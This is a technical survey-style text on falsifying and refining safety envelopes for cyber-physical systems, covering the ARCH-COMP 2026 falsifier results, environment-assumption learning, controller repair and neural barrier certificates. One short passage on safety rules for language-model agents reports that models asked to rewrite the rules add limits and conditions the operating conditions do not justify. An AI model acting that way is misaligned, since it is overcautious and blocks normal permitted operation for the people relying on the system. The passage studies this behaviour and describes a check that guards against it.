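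The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by the signal's range, but the engineer may not know that range in advance. Another is to avoid comparing the margins, as the 2019 paper does. Its method treats the parts of the formula as competing options and works on one at a time, favoring whichever is making progress but occasionally trying the other. The method's success rate hardly changed with scale. ForeSee, a competition tool, extends the idea to larger formulas, using a tree search to choose which part to measure numerically.

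Searching for violations of one part of the formula at a time also helps when an envelope contains several bounds. If one bound is easy to violate, a search on the whole formula may keep returning violations of that bound and never test the others. Shi and colleagues usually pick the most promising part and sometimes pick one at random. The violations they found covered 137.7 per cent more parts of the requirements than Ψ-TaLiRo's did.

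### Gears and other flat objectives

A gearbox can only be in gear 1, 2, 3 or 4, so if the requirement concerns only the gear, robustness is constant across large regions of the input space. Within such a region, a small change to the throttle leaves the robustness unchanged and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool found no violation of AT51 or AT54, the fourth-gear version, in ten trials of up to 100 simulations each, and they attribute this to robustness that stays at fixed levels such as 0.5.

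One remedy is to explore, for instance by favouring inputs that make the system do something new, whatever the robustness. Another is to replace the objective with one that does vary, such as how close the engine is to the point where the gearbox shifts. ATheNA, a tool in the competition, lets the engineer write such an objective and blend it with robustness. A handwritten objective relies on a guess about where the violation lies, and a wrong guess can make the search worse than random sampling. For AT51 and AT54, ATheNA's developers gave robustness no weight. With free-format inputs, their objective for AT51 aimed at particular throttle positions and succeeded in five trials out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in one. Their objective for AT54 aimed for a rising and falling throttle and failed every time, while random sampling succeeded three times.

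Changing the inputs can help more than changing the objective. With stepped inputs, random sampling found violations of both requirements in every trial, after an average of 20.5 simulations for one and 47.9 for the other. The objective was still flat, but violations had become common enough to find without its guidance.

### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in ARCH-COMP 2026, each with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams ran their tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs they found. Khandait, who is also on the Ψ-TaLiRo team, then used a separate program to check that the inputs were within range and violated the requirements.

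AT1 is the familiar requirement that the car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. CC4 concerns five cars in a line, where the falsifier drives the first and the others follow fixed rules. At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch must begin within the next 30 seconds during which the fourth and fifth cars stay at least 8 units apart. These are the successes out of ten with stepped inputs:

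| Tool | Main method | AT1 | CC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random (baseline) | Random sampling | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | Surrogate model | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | Annealing with a handwritten objective | 0 | 1 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 8 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the formula | 8 | 8 |
| GLLMPro | Language model | 10 | no result |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 | 1 |

The two remaining tools, FalCAuN and FlexiFal, have no results for these requirements in this format. For each requirement, 15,000 random inputs produced no violations. CRLFal needed 31 simulations on average for AT1 and 44 for CC4 in its successful trials, while ForeSee needed 473 and 523.

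These figures do not rank the methods fairly, and Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per trial, which makes its results more impressive. Ψ-TaLiRo split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on the same model, and its results are carried over from 2025. ATheNA's developers studied each model to write their objectives, and FlexiFal's developers chose some settings by trial and error. The simulation counts do not include this work.

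The steam condenser was harder. A neural network controls it, and its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The falsifier can vary the input only between 3.99 and 4.01. In 2026, no tool with a reported result found a violation in any of its ten trials, in either input format. But according to Khandait (2025) in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, FReaK, a tool that did not enter in 2026, had found one in all ten trials a year earlier, using free-format inputs and 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a linear surrogate and uses a solver to find the worst trace on it. Several falsifiers can therefore all miss a violation that another finds quickly.

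### Search skill or prior knowledge

GLLMPro violated AT1 with its first simulation in all ten trials, and so did Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool. There are no results to learn from before the first simulation, so this success must come from the language model's prior knowledge rather than skill at searching. The model may have reasoned from general knowledge about cars, and one open model's recorded reasoning supports this: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." It may also have remembered the benchmark, which has been public since 2015. The published results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

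Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a small model without the clues by numbering the inputs instead of naming them and leaving out the requirement. The model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one trial out of ten. With the names and the requirement, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. The result without the clues looks like evidence of search skill, since random sampling finds no violations in 1,500 simulations.

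However, AT1 has an unusually simple answer. Only the first four throttle values and the first two brake values affect the first 20 seconds, and the violation needs the throttle fully open and the brake fully off. A program that randomly set every number to the top or bottom of its range would choose this combination about once in 64 tries. It would find a violation within 100 simulations 79 per cent of the time, taking 38 simulations on average when it succeeded. With only ten trials, the language model's results are not clearly better, and its tendency to choose extreme values may explain most of its success. ATheNA's objective for AT1 also favoured high throttle and low brake, but ATheNA failed in every trial, perhaps because its optimiser came close to the extremes without reaching them.

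Where the answer is less obvious, the advantage shrinks or disappears. On CC5, another requirement for the five cars, the small model succeeded in all ten trials when the inputs were unnamed, after 12 simulations on average. Given the names and the requirement, it succeeded in only five trials, after 59 simulations on average. With stepped inputs on CC5, GLLMPro succeeded in seven of ten trials, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 37 simulations on average. On a controller for a levitating magnet, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' best model succeeded in one of ten trials of 100 simulations each. Random sampling, which had a larger budget, succeeded in every trial, after 39 simulations on average.

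The one-simulation results are therefore mainly evidence of prior knowledge. Such knowledge is still useful to an engineer, because a real car also goes faster with the throttle open, and testing a first guess takes only one simulation. But if such a tool finds no violation, the engineer has mostly learned that the obvious guesses don't produce one. To test how well the tool searches, the engineer could use an unpublished model, rename its signals and put the violation somewhere unexpected.

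### Judging a falsifier before trusting its silence

The most direct test is to plant a violation and see whether the falsifier finds it. One way is to make a known bound slightly too strict and hide the run that breaks it. In the stopping-distance example, the true maximum is 152.9 metres, so a bound of 150 metres is false. Only about one input in 22,000 violates it, so 1,500 random simulations would find a violation only about 7 per cent of the time. A search that follows robustness should find one easily, because robustness falls steadily towards high speed and low friction.

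That test favours falsifiers that concentrate on extreme inputs, so a second test is needed alongside it. Suppose the engineer adds a fault that releases the brakes only when speed is between 20 and 21 metres per second and friction is between 0.50 and 0.51. About one input in 1,800 triggers it, and the robustness values of nearby inputs give no sign of it. Random sampling with 1,500 simulations finds the fault 57 per cent of the time, whereas a search that moves directly to the fastest car on the slipperiest road may never try an input that triggers it. This is a good reason to use random inputs for part of every search.

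Random sampling should also run as a baseline on each planted violation, with the same input format and budget as the falsifier. If the falsifier does no better, its extra complexity doesn't help with that kind of violation. If both find the violation immediately, it was too easy. Planted violations should be as rare as those in the last rounds of a refinement loop.

Most falsifiers make random choices, so a single trial is weak evidence of how reliably they find violations. A tool that finds a planted violation in 8 trials out of 10 will miss it about one time in five, but three independent runs with different random seeds would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These rates apply to violations about as hard to find as the planted ones, and real violations may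 be harder to find.

Finally, the engineer should replay every reported counterexample on the system under test and compute its robustness with a separate program. FalCAuN reported violating CC4 in all ten trials with free-format inputs, but the competition's checker did not confirm the violations. FalCAuN evaluates signals only at separate points in time and can miss what happens in between. In another case, the checker rejected inputs because a throttle angle just under the limit of 61.2 degrees had been rounded up to 61.2 in the submitted file. The checker can also be wrong. In 2025 it rejected several counterexamples for the magnet controller that people then confirmed by hand. In a refinement loop, one false counterexample can loosen the bound permanently, because the learner keeps every trace it receives.

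## Correcting the envelope after a violation

In the stopping-distance example, the learner was right to raise the bound after every violation, because the bound described the car's own behaviour and every run was real. Other violations need different corrections. If a simulated crash depends on something no driver would do, the assumption about drivers should become stricter. If drivers do behave that way, the assumption is fine and the controller needs repair. If the crash happens only in a surrogate model, the envelope should stay as it is.

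### Choosing the correction

An engineer can usually find the right correction by working through five steps:

1. Run the violating input again on the system under test. If the violation does not recur, discard it, and correct the surrogate if it came from one.
2. If the candidate bounds the system's outputs, decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. If it is, loosen the bound to include it. If it is a fault, repair the system.
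3. If the candidate bounds the environment, compare what the environment did with recorded behaviour and physical limits. If it could not really happen, tighten the bound to exclude it. If it could, leave the bound alone and go to step 5.
4. If the candidate is a region of safe states, check whether any permitted action would have kept the system inside. If none would, remove the state from the region. Otherwise, go to step 5.
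5. Check whether a better controller could have prevented the failure. If so, repair the controller. If not, restrict the conditions in which the system may operate.

Discarding a spurious counterexample in step 1 may achieve little if the next search avoids only that input, as in the method of Kundu and colleagues, because nearby inputs in a continuous range are probably spurious too.

Step 5 matters because some crashes are not the controller's fault. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) distinguishes avoidable collisions from those that a pedestrian or another car makes unavoidable. It also favours "glancing" counterexamples, whose robustness is only just negative, such as a collision at very low speed. These show the boundary between passing and failing, and a small repair may prevent them.

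The same choice between loosening and tightening arises in ordinary software. *CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a contract for each function in a C program, stating what the function requires and guarantees. If a function breaks its own contract, the contract is too strong, so the language model relaxes it. If the whole program fails a check that uses the contracts in place of the functions, the contracts are too weak, so the language model strengthens them. The tool records timeouts and internal errors separately so that they do not count as counterexamples.

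### The diesel engine that would not settle

Loosening an output bound is the simplest correction, but it can hide a fault if nobody checks how far the bound has moved. A bug that Jin and colleagues found in a diesel-engine model shows how. The model had more than 4,000 blocks and included an experimental controller for the engine's air supply. The controller had to bring the intake manifold pressure to a reference value after a sudden change in fuel injection.

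The first candidate envelopes bounded the peak pressure. The falsifier refuted seven of them and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. The next template was "from time T onwards, the pressure stays within e of its reference". The designers wanted the smallest T that kept e within 10 per cent of the signal's amplitude.

After four rounds, the settling time T had moved almost to the end of the simulation, which made it useless as a bound, and the error was still larger than the designers would tolerate. In the counterexample, the pressure kept oscillating and never settled. The cause was a wrong value in a lookup table, which stores precomputed control values to save computing time.

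Searching for the oscillation directly would have been harder because the engineers would have needed a requirement that specified its amplitude, frequency and starting time, none of which they knew. To use the settling template, they needed only a general idea of good behaviour, and each new candidate pushed the falsifier towards worse runs.

The designers fixed the table and simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. Bounds learned from the old model no longer applied, so Jin and colleagues ran the loop again. The settling template took 18 rounds and about nine hours, and this time even the worst run settled. The lesson is to inspect the latest trace whenever a parameter reaches the end of its range, before loosening the bound further.

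### Tightening a bound on the environment

Chen and colleagues automate the correction in the other direction. Their data are snapshots, each of which records the state at one moment and what the environment did then. Positive snapshots come from real behaviour, such as logs of human driving. Negative snapshots come from failing runs found by a falsifier called S-TaLiRo. The loop works as follows:

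1. Let the environment do anything within its physical limits.
2. Search for a run that violates the system's requirement. If there is none, stop.
3. Add snapshots from the failing run to the negative data.
4. Fit a bound that keeps every positive snapshot inside and pushes the negative ones out as far as possible.
5. Restrict the environment to the new bound and go back to step 2.

The fitting uses a support vector machine, a program that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. It first turns each snapshot z into a list of numbers φ(z), called features. It then fits a function h(z) = v·φ(z) + c, and the bound permits behaviour wherever h is zero or more. The learner chooses v and c to make a weighted sum of h over all snapshots as small as possible, under two conditions. The length of v may not exceed 1, and h must be at least zero for every positive snapshot. A small sum puts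 the boundary close to the positive snapshots, with the negative ones on the far side. (The formula in the paper's main text has a sign error that would reward keeping negative snapshots inside. The appendix has the correct version.)

An ordinary support vector machine allows some mistakes in both groups. Here, the bound must contain every positive snapshot, though it may also contain some negative ones.

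In the earlier intersection example, the controller's car crosses at 12 metres per second, and a crash occurs if the other car's speed is between 10 and 14.4. Suppose the logs contain cars at 6, 7 and 9 metres per second, and the falsifier has found crashes at 12, 13 and 14. With the other car's speed u as the only feature and equal weights, the best function is h = 9 − u, so the learned limit is 9 metres per second. The next search covers only speeds up to 9 and finds no crash.

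A single flat boundary is often too crude. The learner can add more boundaries, each aimed at the negative snapshots that the earlier ones did not clearly exclude, and the environment must then satisfy all of them. The learner can also fit different boundaries in different parts of the state space.

During the next search, if the falsifier proposes a behaviour outside the bound, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted one. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) uses a penalty instead. An input that breaks the assumption gets such a high score that the optimiser, which minimises the score, moves away from it.

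### Two robots and a lane change

Chen and colleagues tried the loop on two systems. In the first, a robot with a known controller pursues both a moving target and a second robot, and the two robots must stay within communication range. The second robot, whose controller the learner cannot see, spirals towards the first, anticlockwise in the left half of the arena and clockwise in the right half, with some random noise.

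At the start, the falsifier could move the second robot in any direction at up to its top speed, so the robot could easily break contact. After five rounds, the falsifier found no more violations. The learned bound no longer allowed the second robot to flee at full speed, and it placed the switch between the two spirals at 0.003, close to the true position of 0. However, Chen and colleagues had already set the learner to look for a switch along the horizontal axis. The process averaged 4,977 seconds (about 83 minutes) over five runs.

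In the lane-change case, an automated car has to move into the next lane ahead of a human driver within a time limit, without colliding or leaving the road. Its controller plans ahead by assuming that the human's current acceleration will fade away. The positive data come from a database with more than 50 million miles of real, ordinary driving. It is always safer here if the human slows down, so the bound is only a maximum acceleration that depends on the state.

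Without a learned bound, the falsifier made the human driver accelerate and block the lane change. After four rounds, it could no longer find a violation. The mean run time was 29.6 seconds.

Chen and colleagues then removed collision avoidance from the controller, and the falsifier found a crash. This check is important because a loop that tightens the bound after every failure might keep tightening it until even a bad controller passes. The recorded driving presumably prevented that, since the learner could not set a bound that excluded it. But removing collision avoidance is a gross fault, and they did not test a subtle one.

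### Dangerous behaviour that nobody recorded

Such a bound may exclude dangerous behaviour only because it is missing from the data. In the intersection example, the limit of 9 metres per second comes from the fastest car in the logs. If a driver later arrives at 11 metres per second, the controller will make the car it controls crash into them. The falsifier found similar crashes, but the learner excluded them as unrealistic.

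The condition on positive data is the safeguard, because it stops the learner from ruling out anything in the logs. If the logs had included a driver travelling at 11 metres per second, the speed limit would have had to be at least 11. The falsifier would then have found a crash at, say, 10.5, which no speed limit can exclude while permitting 11. The loop could not have removed this violation, so the engineer would have known to repair the controller.

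This works well for recorded behaviour but much less well for anything else. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how often new behaviour will fall outside the bound, but only if that behaviour comes from the same distribution as the recorded data. Drivers may treat an automated car differently from a human-driven one, in which case old logs are a poor guide. Negative snapshots also come only from failures, so the learner excludes the behaviour for which missing data matters most.

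A simple test is to set aside some of the logs before fitting and count how many of their snapshots fall outside the final bound. Chen and colleagues report no such test. Splitting the logs by driver or by road would make the test stricter, because snapshots from one journey resemble each other.

With this safeguard, if a faulty sensor records a car at 40 metres per second, the bound has to permit that speed from then on. The engineer should therefore clean the logs, and should do so before the first search, because once the failures are known it is tempting to delete whichever records make the controller look bad.

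It also helps to know how close the recorded behaviour comes to danger. Mohammadinejad and colleagues learn an assumption from how the system responds to inputs. They label an input good if the system meets its requirement and bad if it doesn't, whether or not the input ever occurs in reality. They add each counterexample as a bad input and tighten the assumption until the falsifier finds no more failures. For the intersection, a simple speed limit learned this way would be just below 10 metres per second.

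That number describes what the system can cope with, while the limit of 9 describes what drivers have done. Treating the tolerance limit as a fact about drivers would be a serious mistake, because the method can exclude common behaviour. Comparing the two numbers is still useful, since a margin of only 1 metre per second between them is a good reason to collect more data or change the controller.

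Even a tolerance limit involves a choice. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between soundness and informativeness. An assumption is sound if the system is safe under all the conditions the assumption permits. A stricter assumption is more likely to be sound but less informative, because it also excludes conditions that the system could handle.

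### Which moments count as violations

A ten-second failing run sampled ten times a second contains 100 snapshots, and most of them may show ordinary behaviour. If the learner labels all of them negative, the few that led to the failure will have little influence on the boundary. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only "important" snapshots, chosen by what they call an ad hoc scheme. They used criteria such as the distance between the robots and, for the lane change, the automated car's sideways position. These choices affect what the bound excludes, so an engineer should report them with the result.

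Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, find the first state in the run that violates the requirement and correct the controller's behaviour from the state before it. In their toy example, an agent on a grid steps left from a safe square onto a forbidden one, and the correction is to move up instead.

On a grid, one step earlier is early enough, but a car has momentum, so the moment just before a crash is usually too late. For the car in the first section, travelling at 25 metres per second and 30 metres behind a stationary one, the last chance to prevent the crash was 0.4 seconds earlier. An engineer can find that moment by restarting the simulation from earlier and earlier points with full braking until the car stops in time. For a bound on the environment, the best snapshots to label negative are probably those around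 the same moment, when the environment's action made the failure unavoidable.

Some failures result from a sequence of actions that are each ordinary on their own. For example, a driver who brakes, accelerates and brakes again may cause a crash without doing anything unusual at any instant. Chen and colleagues' bound applies to one snapshot at a time, so it cannot exclude this sequence without also excluding ordinary braking.

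### Reshaping a safe region

A bound on the environment is dangerous if it leaves out something that happens, but a region of safe states is dangerous if it includes an unsafe state. For a safe region, the strict condition therefore has to apply to the unsafe states. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) builds this into a method for agents that learn by trial and error.

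The program divides the state space into boxes and labels each one safe or unsafe. At first it treats the whole space as safe. When the agent runs into an unsafe state inside a safe box, the program splits the box and encloses the state in a small box labelled unsafe. It must never label a known unsafe state as safe, but it can label some safe states as unsafe, up to a set rate of 5 or 15 per cent, because perfect accuracy could require a huge number of boxes. Treating unvisited states as safe suits exploration, but a supervisor that relies on the region at run time should treat them as unsafe.

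The program then uses the boxes to simulate ways of reaching the unsafe states, and the agent practises avoiding them. Each simulated step has to match a real transition that the agent has experienced. If a step has no match, the program discards the trace as spurious.

In four test environments, the share of safe episodes was on average 40.3 per cent higher than with standard learning algorithms. In one grid environment, it rose from 0.299 to 0.572. The abstract describes the 40.3 per cent as a reduction in violations, but the reported rates imply that violations fell by about 29 per cent on average. Many episodes were still unsafe during exploration with the method.

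### Repairing the controller

When the failure is real and avoidable, the controller has to change. For a conventional controller, that may mean correcting a table or a line of code. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is harder to correct because its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is spread across the weights of a neural network, and retraining to remove one failure may introduce others.

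Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta therefore try to change the policy only near its failures. They first use Bayesian optimisation to search for failing runs by varying uncertain quantities, such as the starting position or the mass of a cart. They then train a second policy that starts just before each violation and learns to avoid it. Finally, they adjust the original policy in small steps towards the second one's actions. They considered letting the second policy override the original in dangerous states, but rejected this because the original would then never learn better ways to avoid the danger.

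They tested the method on four standard control tasks. The table gives the number of failures the search found in up to 200 runs. The figures for the original policy are averages over 20 searches.

| Task | Original policy | Retrained from scratch with the failures included | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 80 | 0 | 89 or 0 |
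| Two-legged walker | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 5 | 0 |

The pendulum result is unclear because the paper's table lists 89 failures after repair, while the text reports none for any task. The same row gives 89 for another policy, so the figure may be a copying error. Repair took fewer training steps than retraining (2.82 million compared with 8 million for the walker).

The zeros mean only that the kind of search used to find the original failures found no more. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee and cannot handle requirements about the order or timing of events.

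Checking each attempted repair by simulation is slow. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) propose training a safety critic, a function that predicts the lowest safety margin a run will reach from a given state. The repair program can then use the critic's predictions instead of simulating every run. But if the critic wrongly predicts that a counterexample is safe, the program won't change the policy to fix it. Their algorithm therefore corrects the critic, then the policy, and repeats both steps until no known counterexamples remain.

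Repeated repairs can undo each other. After the first repair, the critic might learn about the new policy's failures and forget the old ones, and the next repair might then restore the original policy. To address this, Boetius and Leue keep the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. Even so, the outer loop, which searches for new counterexamples after each repair, may not end. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so it is unknown how well this works in practice.

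After any repair to the controller, old traces no longer show how the system behaves, so the engineer has to rerun the stored inputs on the new controller and refit any bound on its outputs. Records of the environment remain useful unless the environment reacts to the controller. For example, other drivers may respond differently to a car that now brakes earlier.

### Correcting the rules for a language-model agent

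The same idea applies to safety rules for language-model agents that run code or control robots. A rule might, for example, block any command that deletes files. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules written by experts and corrects them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules need to cover more if they miss an unsafe run, and they need an exception, such as one for temporary files, if they block a safe run.

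The learner describes each action by 16 to 24 yes-or-no properties, such as "deletes files" or "near a danger zone". A solver searches for the smallest combination of properties that separates the missed unsafe runs from the false alarms. The program uses these properties to generate possible edits to the rules, tests them on the labelled runs and keeps the best. It scores the rules by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe runs caught, and has a maximum of 1.

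Ma and colleagues used 191 code-execution runs and 100 runs of a simulated household robot. The last column comes from a separate test, in which they fitted the rules to 70 per cent of the runs and scored them on the rest.

| | Expert rules | Corrected rules | Rules tested on the remaining 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 0.698 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Household robot | 0.493 | 0.933 | 0.842 |

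For code, false alarms fell from 31 to 2 and missed unsafe runs from 1 to 0. For the robot, missed unsafe runs fell from 35 to 3, but false alarms rose from 0 to 4. The loop took four or five rounds and less than half a minute.

The last column is the most trustworthy. Ma and colleagues say that they tested the corrected rules on new runs, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the data, so the test almost certainly included runs used for fitting. In the separate test, the rules still missed about one in twelve unsafe code runs and one in nine unsafe robot runs. The code results may also be inflated, because a language model wrote the safe runs and was told not to trigger the properties that the rules use.

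*AutoSpec* has no falsifier, so it corrects only mistakes that someone has already labelled. It also lacks a strict condition like those of Chen and colleagues or Ji and Filieri. An edit can improve the F1 score by removing several false alarms, even if it makes the rules miss one more unsafe run. For serious harms, a safer design would reject any edit that stops the rules from catching a known unsafe run.

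The choice of moments matters here too, because people label whole runs but the rules apply to single actions. The learner has to identify which action caused the harm. If the harm came from two ordinary actions in sequence, a rule can detect it only if one of the properties depends on earlier actions.

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) reports that language models asked to rewrite the rules directly tend to tighten limits and sometimes add conditions that the system's stated operating conditions do not justify. The new rule looks safer but restricts normal operation unnecessarily. The paper recommends checking every new or tightened limit against the operating conditions, and sending the rule back for correction if a threshold has changed a lot or a new variable has appeared, even when the model's explanation sounds convincing.

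## Learning neural envelopes with solvers that can prove them

A search for violating runs can miss one. If the engineer has equations for the system, a solver can instead check every state in a region at once. The envelope can then be a neural network over the states, which can represent regions of almost any shape. A verifier replaces the falsifier in the same loop, so a report of no violation proves that none exists in the region checked.

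### Three conditions on a barrier

The network, B, takes a state and returns one number. The envelope is the set of states where B is zero or less. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions that make B a barrier certificate:

1. At every initial state, B is zero or less.
2. At every unsafe state, B is positive.
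3. Wherever B is exactly zero, it is falling as the system moves.

For a run to go from an initial state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. B's rate of change is its slope in each state variable times the rate at which that variable changes, summed over all the variables. Calculating it requires the equations. Some papers reverse the signs, so that B is positive inside the envelope.

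Training can test these conditions only at sampled states. It minimises a loss, a number that grows with the size of the violations:

loss = average of max(0, B + m) over initial samples
+ average of max(0, m − B) over unsafe samples
+ average of max(0, rate of change of B + m) over all samples

The margin m is a small positive number that makes training slightly stricter than the conditions. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind for discrete-time systems. The last terms of that loss cover samples from the whole state space, because nobody knows where B will be zero until training ends. This is stricter than the proof requires, so a network can be valid even if its loss never reaches zero.

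### One round, and a braking car

Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Train B on the current samples.
2. Negate the conditions. The question becomes whether any state is initial with B above zero, unsafe with B at zero or below, or on the boundary with B not falling.
3. Give this question to a solver. If no such state exists, stop, because B is proved.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples and go back to step 1.

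Wooding and colleagues also add 20 points from within 0.1 of each counterexample, so that the new data has some influence on training alongside the hundreds of older samples.

A made-up example shows why one round is rarely enough. A car brakes at a constant 8 metres per second squared towards a stationary obstacle. Its state is the gap d in metres and the speed v, between 1 and 25 metres per second. The gap starts between 65 and 100 metres, and a state is unsafe if the gap is zero or less. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate 8, so a candidate of the form kv − d changes at a rate of v − 8k.

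| Candidate B | State where it fails | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5v − d | gap 37.5 m, speed 25 m/s | B is 0 and rising by 13 per second |
| 3.2v − d | gap 65 m, speed 25 m/s | an initial state has B = 15 |
| 1.6v + 1.6 max(0, v − 12) − d | none | |

The first candidate would have had no loss if every sample had a speed well below 12, where B falls. At the state the solver found, the car needs 39.1 metres to stop and has only 37.5, so the candidate included a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The solver could also have returned a gap of 30 metres at 20 metres per second, where B is also zero and rising but the car stops with 5 metres to spare. Both states refute the candidate, but only the first is dangerous, so a counterexample to a certificate is not necessarily a fault in the system.

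After the first failure, the learner makes the slope steeper, which breaks the condition on initial states. No value of k satisfies both conditions, because the third condition requires k to be above 3.125 and the first requires it to be at most 2.6. The third candidate solves this with a bend at 12 metres per second. Its term max(0, v − 12) is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. On the boundary, B now always falls by at least 0.6 per second, and its highest value at an initial state is −4.2.

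This envelope is valid but conservative. At 25 metres per second it requires a gap of 60.8 metres, over 20 metres more than the car needs. More bends would let the boundary follow the true stopping distance, v²/16, more closely, but the solver would have more to check.

A violation of either of the first two conditions determines whether the learner should lower or raise B at that state. A violation of the third can be fixed in more than one way, because the learner can change the slope of B or move the boundary elsewhere. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* handles the same ambiguity by returning a rule instead of a label. For example, if a later candidate contains the state, it must also contain at least one of the states that the controller can move to from there.

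### Solvers that answer up to a tolerance

When B and the equations contain only polynomials, Z3 can in principle decide exactly whether B is a valid certificate. In one of Wooding and colleagues' examples, a polynomial system with two state variables, Z3 found that the first candidate failed at the state (0, 15/8). This state is neither initial nor unsafe, so the candidate must have failed a condition on how B changes. The loop found a valid certificate in its seventh round.

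Most neural networks and many physical models contain functions such as sines and exponentials. The usual solver for these is dReal, which allows a small error δ chosen by the user. It either proves that no violating state exists or returns a state that counts as a violation when the test for one is loosened by δ, so the counterexample may be spurious.

If the steeper slope in the braking example were 3.126 instead of 3.2, then at 25 metres per second B would fall by 0.008 per second, which is enough to meet the condition. With a δ of 0.01, dReal could still report that state as a violation. Calculating the rate directly at that state would show that it isn't one.

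Spurious counterexamples cannot make an invalid certificate pass, but they can waste rounds. If the condition already holds at the reported state, training has nothing to correct there, and the solver may return the same state again. A training margin m larger than δ usually prevents this, because training pushes B beyond the solver's tolerance. Reducing δ also helps, but makes the solver slower.

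### Neural Lyapunov control

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) popularized this loop for a related problem, proving that a controlled system settles at a rest point. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which, like stored energy, is zero at the rest point, is positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. If the set of states where the function is below some value lies inside the region checked, no run that starts in the set can leave it, so the set can also serve as a safety envelope. Abate describes a similar rule for proving that a computer program terminates, using a function that decreases at every step.

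Chang and colleagues trained the Lyapunov function and the controller together and used dReal to look for violations. They call dReal a falsifier, but it is a verifier in the sense used here. The controller started from a standard linear design, and after training, the region from which the system provably settles was three to six times as large as with that design.

Assuming the published times are in seconds, training took 25.5 seconds and solving took 0.6 seconds for an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables. For a two-link balancing robot with four state variables, training took 6,000 seconds and solving took 458 seconds.

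These proofs had gaps. Near the rest point, the function and its rate of change both approach zero, so tiny numerical errors can look like violations. Chang and colleagues therefore excluded a small ball around the rest point and described disturbances inside it as physically insignificant. By their formula, the pendulum's ball has a radius of 0.2, which includes a stationary pendulum leaning by up to 11 degrees. For two of the four systems, they also relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

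*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) improves on the excluded ball by instead excluding the set where the Lyapunov function is below a small value. The function falls everywhere outside this set, so a run that enters it cannot leave. The method also replaces dReal with a faster kind of verifier.

### Bounding instead of solving

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) observes that most methods for learning barriers and controllers together still rely on solvers like dReal, which scale poorly to deep networks. The main alternative is bound propagation, in which a program calculates a simple function guaranteed to lie below the quantity of interest everywhere in a box of states. If this lower bound is positive throughout the box, so is the quantity. Otherwise, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller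 boxes.

Tighter bounds can greatly reduce the number of boxes a proof needs. Consider proving that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for x between 0 and 1, where its true minimum is 0.05. Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low, and repeated halving needs 15 boxes to finish the proof. With the straight-line bound x² ≥ x − 0.25, the whole expression is at least 0.05, so one box is enough.

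*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply a leading verifier of this kind to control problems. The verifier passes linear bounds through each operation of the network and the system's equations, and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" result gives the learner no state to train on, unless a separate search finds a violation in the unresolved boxes. *Two-Stage Learning* searches the boxes with the worst bounds first.

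Barrier certificates are harder to bound than ordinary network outputs because the third condition involves the network's slopes. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend the method to slopes in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each piece, the program tries to prove that the conditions hold, then that they fail. If it can prove neither, it splits the piece along its longest edge.

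Their test systems have two to four state variables. Some also have a control input, and for these the condition requires only that at least one permitted action keeps the system safe. They gave the same trained networks to dReal where possible.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Time with linear bounds | Pieces examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
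| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
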